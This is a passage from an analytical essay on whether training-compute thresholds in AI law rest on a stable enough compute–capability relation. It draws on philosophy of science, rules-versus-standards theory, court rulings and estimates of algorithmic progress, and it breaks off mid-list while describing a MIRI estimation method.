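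A regulator has to consider how much pressure a threshold puts on developers. A duty to notify and run tests adds relatively little. A ban on models above the line would add much more, because it would greatly increase the reward for reaching the same abilities with less compute. Developers already look for such savings because compute is expensive, so a modest duty may add little to a change that is already under way. The philosophers James Woodward and Sandra Mitchell have developed accounts of generalisations that hold only to a degree, which suit this case better than Marc Lange's sharp division between laws and accidents.

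### Hooker's evidence

Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, Cohere For AI, objected on empirical grounds, writing that the relation between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Later work supports some of her evidence much better than the rest.

She begins with small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, did better than Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B, one of Cohere's own models, easily beat BLOOM with only 4.5% of BLOOM's parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best daily score among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

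These comparisons show that methods improve quickly, but they are weaker evidence against a compute threshold. A model with fewer parameters doesn't always use less compute. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's parameters but used slightly more compute. The large models that lose in Hooker's examples are also mostly older or weaker, so a threshold that caught them would be over-inclusive. To show that a threshold misses dangerous models, she would need examples of small models that match the best of their time, or that have abilities that are dangerous whatever the best models can do. The second kind of example matters more for California, whose law is about deaths and damage, than for the EU, whose test compares a model with the most advanced ones.

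Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* counters that the leading language models have consistently been those that used the most compute. GPT-5 has since been an exception, but Mertens and colleagues found in 2026 that compute was the largest source of progress among the leading models. This weakens Hooker's claim that better methods had contributed as much as compute.

Hooker's point about improvements that add little or nothing to training compute has become stronger since she wrote in July 2024. Reasoning models, which use a lot of compute after training, had not yet appeared. She lists chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps), choosing the best of several answers, and retrieval (looking up outside information). A user could also paste sensitive biological data into the prompt of a model that accepts very long prompts. Hooker also lists distillation,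 in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. The EU's count leaves out the larger model's compute, so distillation can produce a capable model with a low official total. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still treats both run-time compute and distillation as weaknesses of compute thresholds.

Hooker also argues that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She notes that scaling laws have proved reliable only for a model's error in predicting text, and that researchers often fit them to fewer than a hundred models. She makes an exception for writing code, which has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. Later research supports her on particular abilities. Mertens and colleagues found that the efficiency gap between models was far wider in mathematics. They also found Anthropic's models unexpectedly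 good at coding, so even her exception varies by company. Average capability is easier to forecast, as the September 2024 forecast suggests, since it missed only narrowly.

She had an early test case in the lower American threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations. The model xTrimoPGLM had already exceeded it about sixfold, and many others were within a factor of ten, with no obvious change in the danger they posed. Her complaint that laws did not explain how to count FLOP is somewhat weaker, at least in Europe, since the Commission published its guidelines in 2025.

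Hooker concludes that fixed thresholds suit only quantities whose distribution is well known and steady. She gives birth weight and the diagnosis of diabetes as examples, and contrasts their bell-shaped distributions with the lopsided one for compute. The shape matters less than she suggests. A fixed threshold could work for decades on a lopsided distribution that stayed the same, but not on a bell curve that shifted every year. Her case depends on the distribution of compute shifting, and there is good evidence that it does.

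Hooker would still keep compute as one part of an index of risk, with a threshold that adjusts automatically each year. The policy version of her essay, Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, also favours dynamic thresholds. Heim and Koessler describe compute thresholds as one tool among many and want regulators to update them. Both sides expect a number fixed today to become wrong, but Hooker doubts that regulators can keep correcting it by hand, because constant revision takes technical work and damages their credibility.

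### A number that people can plan around

Suppose a company has reserved chips and a budget to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's upper threshold, and legislators lower that threshold to 5 × 10^24 halfway through training. The company would then have to pay for tests and reports that it had no reason to expect.

Perhaps the best practical reason to want a lawlike relation is that a fixed compute threshold keeps covering the same abilities only if the relation between compute and capability is stable. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. A legislator who chose a threshold of 10^25 operations would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^24 after two years to keep covering the same abilities. If the threshold stayed at 10^25, models at the threshold would by then be as capable as models that had once needed 9 × 10^25.

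Legislators can reduce this problem for developers, though. An amendment can apply only to training runs that begin after a certain date, or it can allow time to comply, as the EU did when it gave developers two more years for models already on the market in August 2025. Developers then need the threshold to last for one training run, with some notice before it changes, so the scaling relation behind it doesn't have to be permanent.

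Regulators have a different planning problem, which a fixed threshold makes worse. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more models added each year than the year before. An office that hired staff for a handful of models would be overwhelmed. Announcing a timetable of threshold changes in advance could help both regulators and developers, but setting one would require knowing roughly how fast the scaling relation is changing. Heim and Koessler say that the trends relevant to updating thresholds still need both empirical and theoretical research.

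### How much stability is left to ask for

Given these replies, a compute-based rule does not need a law of nature, but it still needs a relation that meets three conditions, which a convenient correlation may not. The relation has to hold among models built by methods similar to those behind the evidence. It has to survive the changes developers are likely to make in response to the rule, which depend on how heavy the duties are. It also has to last from the day legislators choose the threshold until an amended one can take effect, which may be much longer than a single training run.

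Legislators also need to decide how much error is tolerable, since a relation that shifts by a tenth in that time is a different basis for a rule from one that shifts tenfold. If they rely on compute without settling these points, they still assume some stability but give no one a way to check it.

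## Can a relation that is stable only to a degree be enough?

Biologists have long used generalisations that hold for a time, in some organisms and with exceptions. Philosophers of biology have argued for decades about whether these are laws, and two of them, Sandra Mitchell and James Woodward, have described what makes such a generalisation reliable enough to use. Their accounts suit the relation between training compute and capability, which also has exceptions and depends on changing circumstances. But they disagree on a point that matters for regulation, where the people subject to a rule can change the relation it relies on.

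### Laws that could have been otherwise

Mitchell's main example is Gregor Mendel's law of segregation. Genes in a sexually reproducing organism come in pairs, and under the law half of the organism's sperm or egg cells carry one member of a pair and half carry the other. Geneticists use the law to predict what offspring will inherit. It holds only because natural selection at some point favoured organisms that divided their gene pairs evenly. Some genes are exceptions and end up in more than half of the sperm or egg cells. One such gene in house mice also causes sterility, but a gene that did this without harming its carriers could spread and undermine the law.

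The philosopher John Beatty concluded from cases like this that biology has no laws of its own, since a real law could not have been otherwise. Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, replied that every scientific law depends on conditions that might have been different. Fourier's law of heat conduction, for example, depends on the universe not having reached a uniform temperature. Physicists rarely mention this condition because it has held since the first minutes after the Big Bang and is extremely unlikely to change. The conditions behind Mendel's law are more complicated and more fragile, but Mitchell considers this a difference of degree.

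She calls her approach pragmatic because it starts from what scientists use laws for. They want to know what to expect in cases they have not examined, so that they can predict, explain and intervene. A pragmatic law is a generalisation that serves these purposes to some degree, even if it is not universal and has exceptions.

Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, arranged familiar examples on a scale. The conservation of mass-energy is at one end, and at the other is the statement that all the coins in Nelson Goodman's pocket are copper, which anyone could make false by dropping in a quarter. Mendel's law comes in between, and so does the statement that no gold sphere is more than 100 metres across. Mitchell puts the gold statement closer to the laws than the coin statement because it depends on how stars produced gold and how the solar system formed, so only a different cosmic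 history could have made it false. Philosophers usually class both statements as accidents, but a simple division into laws and accidents leaves out this difference.

A relation's place on that scale reflects what Mitchell calls stability, which is how far the conditions behind it persist across space and time. She separates stability from strength, which is how tightly the relation determines the outcome where it holds. Mendel's law is weaker in this sense than Galileo's law of falling bodies, because it gives only even odds on which of two alleles a sperm cell will carry, while Galileo's law gives a definite answer.

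Another of her dimensions is degree of abstraction, which is how much detail a relation leaves out. The right degree depends on the question. For example, water molecules differ in which isotopes, or variants, of hydrogen and oxygen they contain. Someone studying tides can ignore this, but a chemist using magnetic resonance cannot, because the variants of hydrogen behave differently there.

A relation's stability determines which new cases it covers, and its strength determines how confident a person can reasonably be about each of them. Mitchell adds that anyone who uses a less than universal law needs evidence about where it has held before, and needs more of it when conditions are less stable. Scientists still use the conservation of matter every day, although it fails in nuclear reactions, because they know it fails there.

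Mitchell also argues that how accurate a relation must be depends on its purpose. A crude relation between a chemical and dead insects may be enough for killing pests, but making bees reproduce faster may require knowing the mechanism in detail. By the same principle, a compute threshold used as a filter can rest on a cruder relation than a ban can.

### Woodward's test

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a relation between X and Y invariant if it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on X. He defines an intervention on X, with respect to Y, as a change in X that can affect Y only through X.

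His example is a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both the low reading and the storm that follows, so readings and storms go together reliably. If someone instead picks readings at random and fixes the dial at each one, storms will come and go as before, and the correlation will disappear. By contrast, if someone heats the gas in a sealed, rigid container, its pressure rises by the amount that the ideal gas law predicts.

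Like stability, invariance comes in degrees. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but only up to a point. Past that point, it deforms or breaks. Woodward still counts the relation between stretch and force as explanatory within its range.

Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, argued against Mitchell that stability is the wrong thing to look for. Every region of space contains faint radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. This generalisation is extremely stable, but warming the radiation in one region would leave the others unchanged, because all of them owe their temperature to the early universe. A relation can also be invariant without being widespread. A description of how one kind of neural circuit responds to stimulation can show how to change the response even if few species have that circuit.

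The disagreement matters for compute because developers control the quantity that regulators measure. If regulators only observed developers, a mere correlation between compute and capability would be enough, just as a sailor can use a barometer to predict storms even though barometers do not cause them. But if a port charged shipowners a fee whenever their barometers fell, some owners would tamper with them. A compute threshold likewise gives developers a reason to keep their compute low.

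The threshold has some protection that the port's fee lacks, because compute helps cause capability. The single-recipe scaling experiments are very close to interventions in Woodward's sense, so a developer who avoids the threshold only by using less compute ends up with a less capable model, the kind the law was meant to leave alone.

A developer could also stay under the threshold without losing capability by finding a better method. This is not an intervention on compute in Woodward's sense, because the new method also affects capability independently of compute. The regulator needs to know whether the relation is stable, meaning that it holds when methods change, and the invariance that researchers find within one recipe doesn't guarantee that.

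Woodward's test also doesn't cover comparisons between companies. He requires a relation to hold only for the system being explained, so Mendel's law can explain inheritance in one population even if other populations violate it. That is enough for a developer using its own scaling curve to decide how many chips to rent, but a regulator also needs the relation to carry over from one company's models to another's.

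A compute rule needs a relation between compute and capability that is both invariant and stable to some degree. Without invariance, developers could cut compute and keep the capability. The relation must also be stable enough for a number that was right for the models in the evidence to stay right for other companies and in the following year.

### Pragmatic laws and mere trends

If being a law is a matter of degree, any trend that has lasted a few years might seem to qualify. Woodward raises a version of this worry about Mitchell's scale. On that scale, the generalization that all the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper differs from the conservation of mass-energy only in the stability of the conditions each depends on. Woodward thinks the generalization about the coins explains nothing, since putting a dime in the pocket does not turn it into copper. He proposes that a relation must hold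 under at least some interventions to be explanatory, and that relations meeting this requirement differ in how wide a range of interventions they survive.

In *Every View is a View From Somewhere*, the philosopher H.K. Andersen defends Mitchell, arguing that a law differs from a record of events in what it rules out. Scientists use laws to work out what must, could and could not happen, and a law can do this even if it applies only to one kind of system in narrow conditions. A model of protein folding, for example, can show that a protein could take only two other shapes. Andersen adds that the conditions are part of the law's statement, so the law does not apply outside them.

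This works well for proteins, where scientists know a good deal about which conditions matter. For compute, a legislator would have to turn a trend into a claim that rules something out and names its conditions, such as "Nobody using the methods published by 2024 could build a model as capable as that year's best with 10^24 FLOP." If that claim is true, it is a pragmatic law, although a short-lived one. Most of the debate about thresholds has been about statements that only describe past models, such as "Models above 10^25 FLOP have been among the most capable."

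Lange holds that laws differ from accidents in kind, but his account of laws outside physics is closer to Mitchell's. As the philosopher Anya Plutynski describes it in *Sometimes You Ride the Pegasus, Sometimes You Take the Road*, each science treats certain background conditions as constant, and its laws are the truths that hold under every supposition relevant to that science. Ecologists, for instance, assume that the sun will not go out and that the seasons will stay fairly regular. By this standard, there could be laws about compute if regulators treated current training methods as background conditions.

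Plutynski accepts that such a boundary is possible in principle, but she objects that researchers often do not know all the conditions their generalisations depend on, and that sciences borrow from one another too freely for anyone to settle the list of conditions. The problem is worse for compute, because developers are paid to change the condition that a regulator would have to treat as constant.

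Plutynski also gives policy examples that help the case for an imperfect relation. Most people would not call it a law of nature that smoking causes lung cancer, or that small, isolated populations are more likely to die out, but both generalisations are well enough established to support federal rules on cigarette advertising and endangered species. The comparison is limited because a compute threshold can encourage developers to change how much capability they get from their compute, whereas advertising restrictions do not change what smoke does to the lungs.

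### How the compute relation measures up

Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold efficiency gap, which suggests that the relation between compute and capability is only moderately stable across developers. One number can cover all developers only if they know roughly the same things. Published research and engineers who change employers spread that knowledge, but a company that kept a large improvement secret would break the pattern.

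The relation is less stable across methods. Chinchilla in 2022 and reasoning models from late 2024 each changed how much compute a given ability required, although more compute still produced better models under each new method.

Mitchell's idea of abstraction helps to explain this. The statement "with a given method, more compute produces a better model" leaves out almost every detail, and it has held through every major change of method since 2020. The statement "a model needs about 10^25 FLOP to be among the best" is much more specific and holds only for certain methods and years. A compute threshold depends on the specific statement, but the long success of scaling is mainly evidence for the abstract one.

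How many years the specific statement lasts depends on the drift, which current estimates put at severalfold a year.

The relation's strength depends on what a regulator uses it for. A single model's compute gives only a rough estimate of its score, but compute tracks progress among the leading models much more closely. A filter relies mostly on this second pattern because it is meant to include the most advanced models of the day.

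The usual compute threshold also relies on very abstract measures of both compute and capability. A total count of operations leaves out the kind of training and the quality of the data, and "capability" averages writing, mathematics, coding and everything else. This may be harmless when a regulator wants to know whether a model is generally advanced, much as isotopes are irrelevant to tides. But the missing details matter when the concern is help with making a biological weapon. The lower American threshold for biological models included one of these details, but Hooker's evidence about xTrimoPGLM suggests that this was not enough.

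One advantage of a compute threshold is its simplicity. Mitchell lists simplicity among the features that make a generalisation useful, and notes that people have navigated by rules from Ptolemy's astronomy, which wrongly placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. A count of operations can likewise be more useful than a more accurate formula that few officials could apply.

### Moore's law as a tool for planning

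Chipmakers planned for about half a century around a trend that nobody seriously took for a law of nature. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the most economical number of components per chip had been doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for ten years. In 1975 he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years. From the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that set out what equipment and materials suppliers needed to have ready and when. The international roadmap had a new edition every two years, and the last came out in 2016, after the doublings had begun to take longer.

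Moore's law does badly on Woodward's test because it relates the number of components on a chip to the date, and nobody can intervene on the date. It was stable for a long time anyway, partly because planners relied on it. Each company invested enough to keep to the schedule because it expected its rivals to do the same. A compute threshold instead gives a company that wants to avoid the duties it triggers a reason to weaken the relation between compute and capability. That relation can therefore be less durable than Moore's law, even though experimenters can manipulate its cause.

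The history of chips also includes a proxy that failed. For decades, buyers could assume that a processor with more transistors was faster, because smaller transistors could switch faster without making the chip much hotter. Around the mid-2000s, clock speeds levelled off while transistor counts kept rising. Moore's law still held, but transistor counts no longer predicted clock speed.

Engineers noticed quickly because anyone could look up a chip's transistor count and measure its speed. Outsiders can test an AI model's capability after release, but they often have only rough estimates of its compute, as with GPT-5. The same kind of failure could therefore go on for some time before a regulator had firm evidence of it.

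### Stable for one revision cycle, with detectable failure

These comparisons suggest a standard that a compute rule could meet. The relation must hold well enough for at least one revision cycle, which is the time from choosing a threshold to the day an amended one takes effect. Regulators must also be able to detect when the relation no longer holds.

"Well enough" depends on how much error legislators will accept. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by the same factor, g, every year. Suppose also that legislators will accept a threshold up to m times higher than it should be. If the threshold was right at the start, it stays acceptable for this many years:

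t = ln(m) / ln(g)

If g is 3, t is about 2.1 years when legislators accept a tenfold error and one year when they accept only a threefold error. They can gain time by setting the threshold too low at first. At the same rate, a threshold that begins ten times too low and ends ten times too high lasts about 4.2 years, but for the first half of that time it covers many models that give no cause for concern.

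The formula assumes steady drift. A sudden change, such as a new training method at one company, could use up the whole margin at once, which is why the standard also requires that failure be detectable. The relation depends on several conditions, and their failures are not equally easy to see:

| Condition behind the relation | What would break it | How a regulator could find out |
|---|---|---|
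| Developers' methods are about equally efficient | One company makes a large improvement and keeps it secret | By testing its models, since the compute figure would look ordinary |
| Training, more than use, determines what a model can do | Users or developers spend far more compute each time the model runs | By testing the model with different amounts of run-time compute |
| Developers do not rely on a much larger model's outputs | Distillation, which leaves the larger model's compute out of the EU count | From the developer's disclosures about its training data |
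| General ability keeps pace with dangerous abilities | Training aimed at one skill, such as hacking | By testing for that skill |

Almost every entry in the last column requires someone to examine the model itself, which under the present rules happens mainly to models above the threshold. If the threshold is too low, regulators will find out from the notifications and test results they receive about harmless models. They are less likely to find out that it is too high, which is the more serious mistake, because the evidence would come from models that nobody has to report.

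The standard still requires stability, but over a shorter period. Within each cycle, legislators have to draw conclusions about models that do not exist yet, and Goodman's problem about unexamined emeralds applies to the next two years as well as to the next fifty. Their conclusions are more reasonable over a shorter period because the new models will resemble those in the evidence more closely. A timetable of threshold changes announced in advance would also assume that methods will improve at a regular rate, a trend that could break.

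### Mitchell on policy

In *Unsimple Truths* (2009), Mitchell applied her view of science to policy. A review of the book, *When the world is complex, how should we think and act?* (2014), quotes her description of the world's "tractable, understandable, evolved, and dynamic complexity". If relations in such a world hold only under conditions that may change, a policymaker who waits for one firm prediction and then fixes a policy to match it will probably be wrong eventually. Mitchell favours adaptive management, in which policymakers act on the best knowledge they have, monitor the results and revise the policy as they learn.

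Adaptive management, which began in natural resource management, requires more than a willingness to change course. Robin Gregory describes it in *Learning and Adaptive Management* as a set of carefully planned and monitored policy "experiments" in which managers compare the effects of different treatments. A fisheries agency might set different catch limits in several similar lakes, count the fish each year and adjust the limits accordingly.

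Current compute rules are only partly adaptive by Gregory's definition, because authorities can amend the thresholds but nobody designed them as experiments. The gap between the European and Californian thresholds still allows a rough comparison. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU's duties for systemic risk but not under California's law, so its European test results could help to show whether California's threshold is too high. There is no similar evidence about the EU's threshold, because neither law requires tests of general-purpose models just below it. A regulator following Gregory's definition would test a sample of those models every year.

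Some specialists in environmental policy are wary of adaptive management. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, the legal scholar Holly Doremus argues that enthusiasm for it has outrun evidence of its usefulness, and that managers should adopt it only where it promises better results. Whether it does so for compute rules depends largely on timing. If regulators need three years to gather evidence and amend a threshold, but the relation moves outside the accepted error in two, the new threshold will arrive a year after the old one stopped being acceptable.

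## How good must an imperfect proxy be before it is written into law?

Legislators often base rules on generalisations they know are wrong in some cases. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults drive, yet we accept it without a scientific law connecting age to careful driving. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer built a theory of rules around this feature in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). His theory offers a good defence of compute thresholds, and also helps explain how a threshold can stay in force after it has stopped working.

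### Rules that apply even where they are wrong

In *Rules and the Rule of Law* (1991), an article that summarises the book's argument, Schauer compares descriptive rules, such as the laws of gravity, with prescriptive rules, which tell people what to do, such as the laws of New Jersey. Both kinds are general, and both may hold only for the most part. "Swiss cheese has holes" is a fair description even though some Swiss cheese has none. Similarly, the driving age rests on the generalisation that people under sixteen are usually not responsible enough to drive.

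People can treat such a generalisation as a rule of thumb or as a rule. Suppose a restaurant puts up a "no dogs" sign so that animals will not disturb its customers. A manager who treats the sign as a rule of thumb will admit a well-behaved guide dog and turn away a bear. A manager who treats it as a rule will turn away the guide dog too, and will need some other reason to keep out the bear. Schauer calls a generalisation "entrenched" when people follow it even when it does not serve its purpose, and in his account entrenchment makes it a rule.

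The compute laws differ in how firmly they entrench their thresholds. In California, a broadly capable model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it turns out to be mediocre. The EU's threshold of 10^25, which a provider can contest, is closer to what Schauer calls an epistemic presumption, something people treat as true until they have sufficient reason to believe it is not.

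A legal rule and a scientific law have to pass different tests. A responsible fifteen-year-old does not prove the driving age false, as a piece of copper that did not conduct electricity would disprove "all copper conducts," because an instruction is neither true nor false. The case for a rule depends on how it compares with letting officials depart from it. They would correct some of its mistakes and make others of their own, and Schauer would have legislators weigh the rule's mistakes against the officials' by how often they happen and how much harm they do. One of his examples is the American rule that police need a court order for electronic surveillance except in certain emergencies. It probably prevents some justified surveillance, but officers free to make their own exceptions would also make bad ones.

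On this view, a compute threshold has to do better than the alternative, which before training is mostly an official's guess.

The legal scholar Clayton Gillette, using Schauer's terms, writes in *Rules and Reversibility* that lawmakers expect a rule to advance its objective in a "substantial majority" of the cases it covers. That standard seems right for a rule that settles the outcome, such as the driving age. A filter can work with a much lower success rate, because its false alarms do only modest damage.

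One drawback of entrenching a rule in law is that it will sometimes produce plainly silly results. Congress once required holders of certain mining claims to file papers before December 31, when it almost certainly meant by the end of the year. In *United States v. Locke* (1985), the Supreme Court held that owners who had filed on December 31 were too late.

The other drawback matters more for compute. Schauer separates the power to apply a rule from the power to revise it, and people who have only the first must keep applying a rule they know is out of date. For instance, the US Constitution guarantees a jury in federal civil cases worth more than twenty dollars, a sum set in 1791 that Congress cannot adjust for inflation by ordinary statute. A scientist can stop using a generalisation the day she learns it no longer holds, but a regulator who learns that the 10^25 threshold now picks out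 the wrong models has to wait for someone with the power to amend it. It is also easy to miss that an entrenched rule is becoming less accurate, because people expect some errors and each new one looks normal.

### When it pays to fix the number in advance

Legislators could avoid entrenching a number by writing a standard instead, such as a duty on developers of "highly capable" models, and leaving regulators or courts to decide which models qualify. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) analyzes this choice economically and distinguishes rules from standards by whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a duty to drive safely is a standard.

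A rule costs more to make, because someone has to gather the information and settle the content at the start, including for situations that may never arise. A standard costs more to use, because each person has to work out what it requires and each official has to decide afresh. Rules therefore suit situations that come up often and resemble one another. In a simplified version of this reasoning, a rule is cheaper when

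n × (s − r) > R

Here n is the number of cases the rule will cover before someone replaces it, s and r are the costs of deciding one case under a standard and under the rule, and R is the cost of setting the rule. Suppose that choosing a good compute threshold costs €2 million, judging a model under a standard costs €100,000, and checking its compute costs €10,000. The threshold pays for itself after 23 models, so at ten models a year it has to last about two years and three months.

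Frequent revision raises a rule's cost per model because each version covers fewer models (a smaller n). If drift forced legislators to set a new threshold every year, the rule would cost €2.1 million a year for ten models, and the standard €1 million. With thirty models a year, the rule would be cheaper, at €2.3 million against €3 million for the standard. Growth in the number of models can therefore offset some of the cost of revising the rule.

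The calculation probably exaggerates the burden of revision. A second threshold should be easier to set than the first, since regulators will have the notifications and test results that the first one produced. Drift also makes standards more work to apply, because last year's decision that a certain model was highly capable is a poor guide to this year's models, and officials must judge again.

Kaplow also distinguishes when a law's content is decided from how complex the law is. A legislator can write a detailed rule, and an official can apply a standard crudely. A compute rule could set different numbers for different kinds of training, for example, as the rescinded American order did for biological models. Critics say thresholds cover some models they shouldn't and miss others they should cover. Some of that error comes from using one number for everything, and legislators could reduce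 it while keeping a fixed rule.

The EU combines a standard, "high impact capabilities", with a rule, the 10^25 threshold. If the threshold becomes a poor proxy, the standard remains, but someone then has to do the work of applying it model by model.

### What courts ask of a number

Once a regulator has chosen a number, companies may challenge it in court. In the United States, judges ask whether an agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious", which means roughly that the agency ignored something important or could not give a sensible explanation. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many such challenges, considered a proxy much like compute in *WorldCom, Inc. v. FCC* (2001).

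The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited the prices that local telephone companies charged long-distance companies for connecting calls. It wanted to loosen the limits where competition had grown, but it lacked reliable data on competitors' revenues and facilities. It therefore counted how many of a local company's wire centers, the buildings where its lines meet, contained rivals' equipment. For one type of service, a local company gained some freedom over prices when rivals had equipment in 15% of its wire centers in a metropolitan area, and much more at 50%. It could also qualify with fewer centers if those brought in enough revenue.

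WorldCom, AT&T and other long-distance companies argued that equipment in a building was a poor proxy for actual competition. Judge David Sentelle (2001), writing for the court, upheld the FCC's order. The agency had explained that rivals cannot easily recover what they invest in installing equipment, so its presence discourages a local company from trying to drive them out. It had examined a few local markets to see how much competition accompanied a given amount of equipment, and it had required more equipment where it granted more freedom. It had also argued that a clear test anyone could verify would save administrative work. The FCC admitted that setting such thresholds "is not an exact science". The court did not require exactness, but checked that the numbers fell within a zone of reasonableness and had a sensible connection to the problem.

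The FCC also said it would rather give some companies pricing freedom before every customer had an alternative supplier than wait, because it thought delay would do more harm. Similarly, it measured competition across whole metropolitan areas because checking each wire center separately would have been too much work for the protection it offered.

The ruling settled whether the FCC had chosen reasonably in 1999, not whether the proxy would keep working. The FCC suspended the triggers in 2012, after more than a decade in force, because it concluded that they did not accurately reflect competition.

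EU courts also give lawmakers broad discretion over complex technical matters, but they expect to see the facts behind the choice. In *Spain v Council* (2006), the Court of Justice considered a reform of cotton subsidies that kept 35% of the aid tied to growing cotton. The Council had relied on a study of whether cotton would remain profitable, but the study left out some labour costs, and nobody had examined the effect on the factories that process the crop. The Court annulled the scheme, holding that the EU institutions must at least be able to set out the basic facts on which their choice depended.

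In *Afton Chemical* (2010), the EU Court of Justice upheld a numerical limit despite scientific uncertainty. EU legislators had restricted MMT, a metallic fuel additive that might harm health, to 6 milligrams of manganese per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014. A producer argued that the evidence did not support the limits. The Court found no manifest error, since legislators may take precautions while the size of a risk is still uncertain. The law required the Commission to develop a way of testing such additives and provided for the limit to be revised in light of the results.

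The test for agencies does not apply to the 10^26 thresholds in California and New York, because legislators wrote them into the statutes themselves. If a developer argued that the number was irrational, a court would require much less justification. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that a legislature may draw an economic line based on reasonable speculation, without any evidence. A threshold can therefore be lawful even if nobody has measured how well it works.

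### A proxy that improves and fails at once

Measuring how well a threshold works takes at least two numbers, such as the share of worrying models it flags and the share of flagged models that are worrying, and these can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, developers release 100 models in year one, 10 of which have abilities the law is meant to address. The threshold flags 30 models, including 9 of those 10. By year two, better training methods have let more developers build such models with less compute. Developers release 150 models, 25 of which have those abilities, and the threshold flags 40 models, including 15 of those 25. The share of worrying models flagged has fallen from 90% to 60%, while the share of flags that are correct has risen from 30% to 37.5%.

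| Hypothetical result | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Models released | 100 | 150 |
| Models of concern | 10 | 25 |
| Models flagged | 30 | 40 |
| Flagged and of concern | 9 | 15 |
| Share of concerning models caught | 9 / 10 = 90% | 15 / 25 = 60% |
| Share of flags that are right | 9 / 30 = 30% | 15 / 40 = 37.5% |
| Concerning models missed | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless models flagged | 21 | 25 |

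A regulator that sees only the flagged models will think the threshold has improved, because its staff find 15 worrying models instead of 9 and spend a smaller share of their time on harmless ones. Meanwhile, the number of worrying models that nobody examines has risen from 1 to 10.

The share of correct flags rose because worrying models became more common, even though the proxy became weaker. If the regulator had picked models at random, 10% of its picks would have been of concern in year one and about 17% in year two. Models flagged by the threshold were of concern three times as often as random picks in the first year, but only 2.25 times as often in the second.

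A single accuracy figure does not help either. The threshold classified 78 of the 100 models correctly in year one and 115 of the 150, or about 77%, in year two. Accuracy barely changed because most models in both years were harmless and below the threshold.

To learn about the misses, the regulator would have to examine some models that the threshold did not flag. In year two there are 110 of these, and 10 are worrying. Testing a random 22 of them would turn up two worrying models on average, with about a one-in-ten chance of finding none.

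### What legislators would have to write down

Nobody can tell whether the threshold in this example passed or failed in year two without knowing what it was meant to do. For others to be able to test a threshold, a legislator would have to state four things.

The first is its purpose, stated precisely enough that someone could count the models of concern. The EU wants to pick out models that match the most advanced ones, which is fairly easy to check against benchmark scores. California is concerned with deaths and large-scale damage, which are much harder to turn into a count of models, so its legislators would probably have to name particular abilities, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon.

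Legislators would also have to say how many misses and false alarms they will tolerate. They might require that the threshold catch at least 80% of concerning models and that at least a quarter of the models it flags be concerning. The hypothetical threshold meets both requirements in year one and fails the first in year two. The right figures depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 sets a figure for misses or false alarms.

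Such targets are hard to check when there are few concerning models. If ten appear in a year, a threshold that catches 80% on average would catch seven or fewer about one year in three by chance alone, so one such year is weak evidence that the threshold has become less effective. Catching only 15 out of 25 is much stronger evidence, since a threshold that was still 80% effective would catch so few only about 2% of the time. Legislators could ask regulators to combine several years' results, but it would then take longer to learn that the threshold had failed.

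The last item is a date by which someone with the power to revise the threshold must compare its results with these figures. The comparison will be meaningful only if the regulator starts testing a sample of unflagged models well before that date.

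## How fast does the link between compute and capability shift?

Researchers usually measure how fast the link between compute and capability shifts by algorithmic efficiency, the factor by which better methods and data cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Their estimates range from a factor of about 3 per year to about 60. A compute threshold becomes ten times too high in about two years at the low estimate and in less than seven months at the high one.

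### Estimates from 3 times a year to 60

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected the errors of about 230 language models, published between 2012 and 2023, on standard bodies of text. They then adjusted the 2022 scaling law so that each parameter and each training token counted for a little more every year, as though better methods had enlarged the model and its data. The best-fitting rate implied that the compute needed for a given error halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months). This means the compute needed fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year (interval 1.8 to 5.3).

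This estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training. It is also doubtful over long periods. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, it implies a 22,000-fold saving in compute, but Ho and Besiroglu's team never saw even a 10,000-fold saving in their data. They warned that nobody had shown that a very small model could match a much larger one by using every modern improvement.

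The December 2025 estimate comes from Ho and colleagues, an overlapping team, and uses their formula capability = k × ln(F) + b. Among the leading models, b, the term for better methods, rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply F, the training compute, by

exp(0.297 / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A developer using this year's methods therefore needs about a sixth of last year's compute to reach the same capability. This result is fragile because k is in an exponent and was estimated from only twelve Llama models. With the Llama 2 models alone, the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 a year, and with the Llama 3.1 models alone, by a factor of 20. Across the three Llama families, the range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

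The highest figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, also from December 2025. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Its method is more direct:

1. Take models from 2023 to 2025 with reasonably good compute estimates, and their scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
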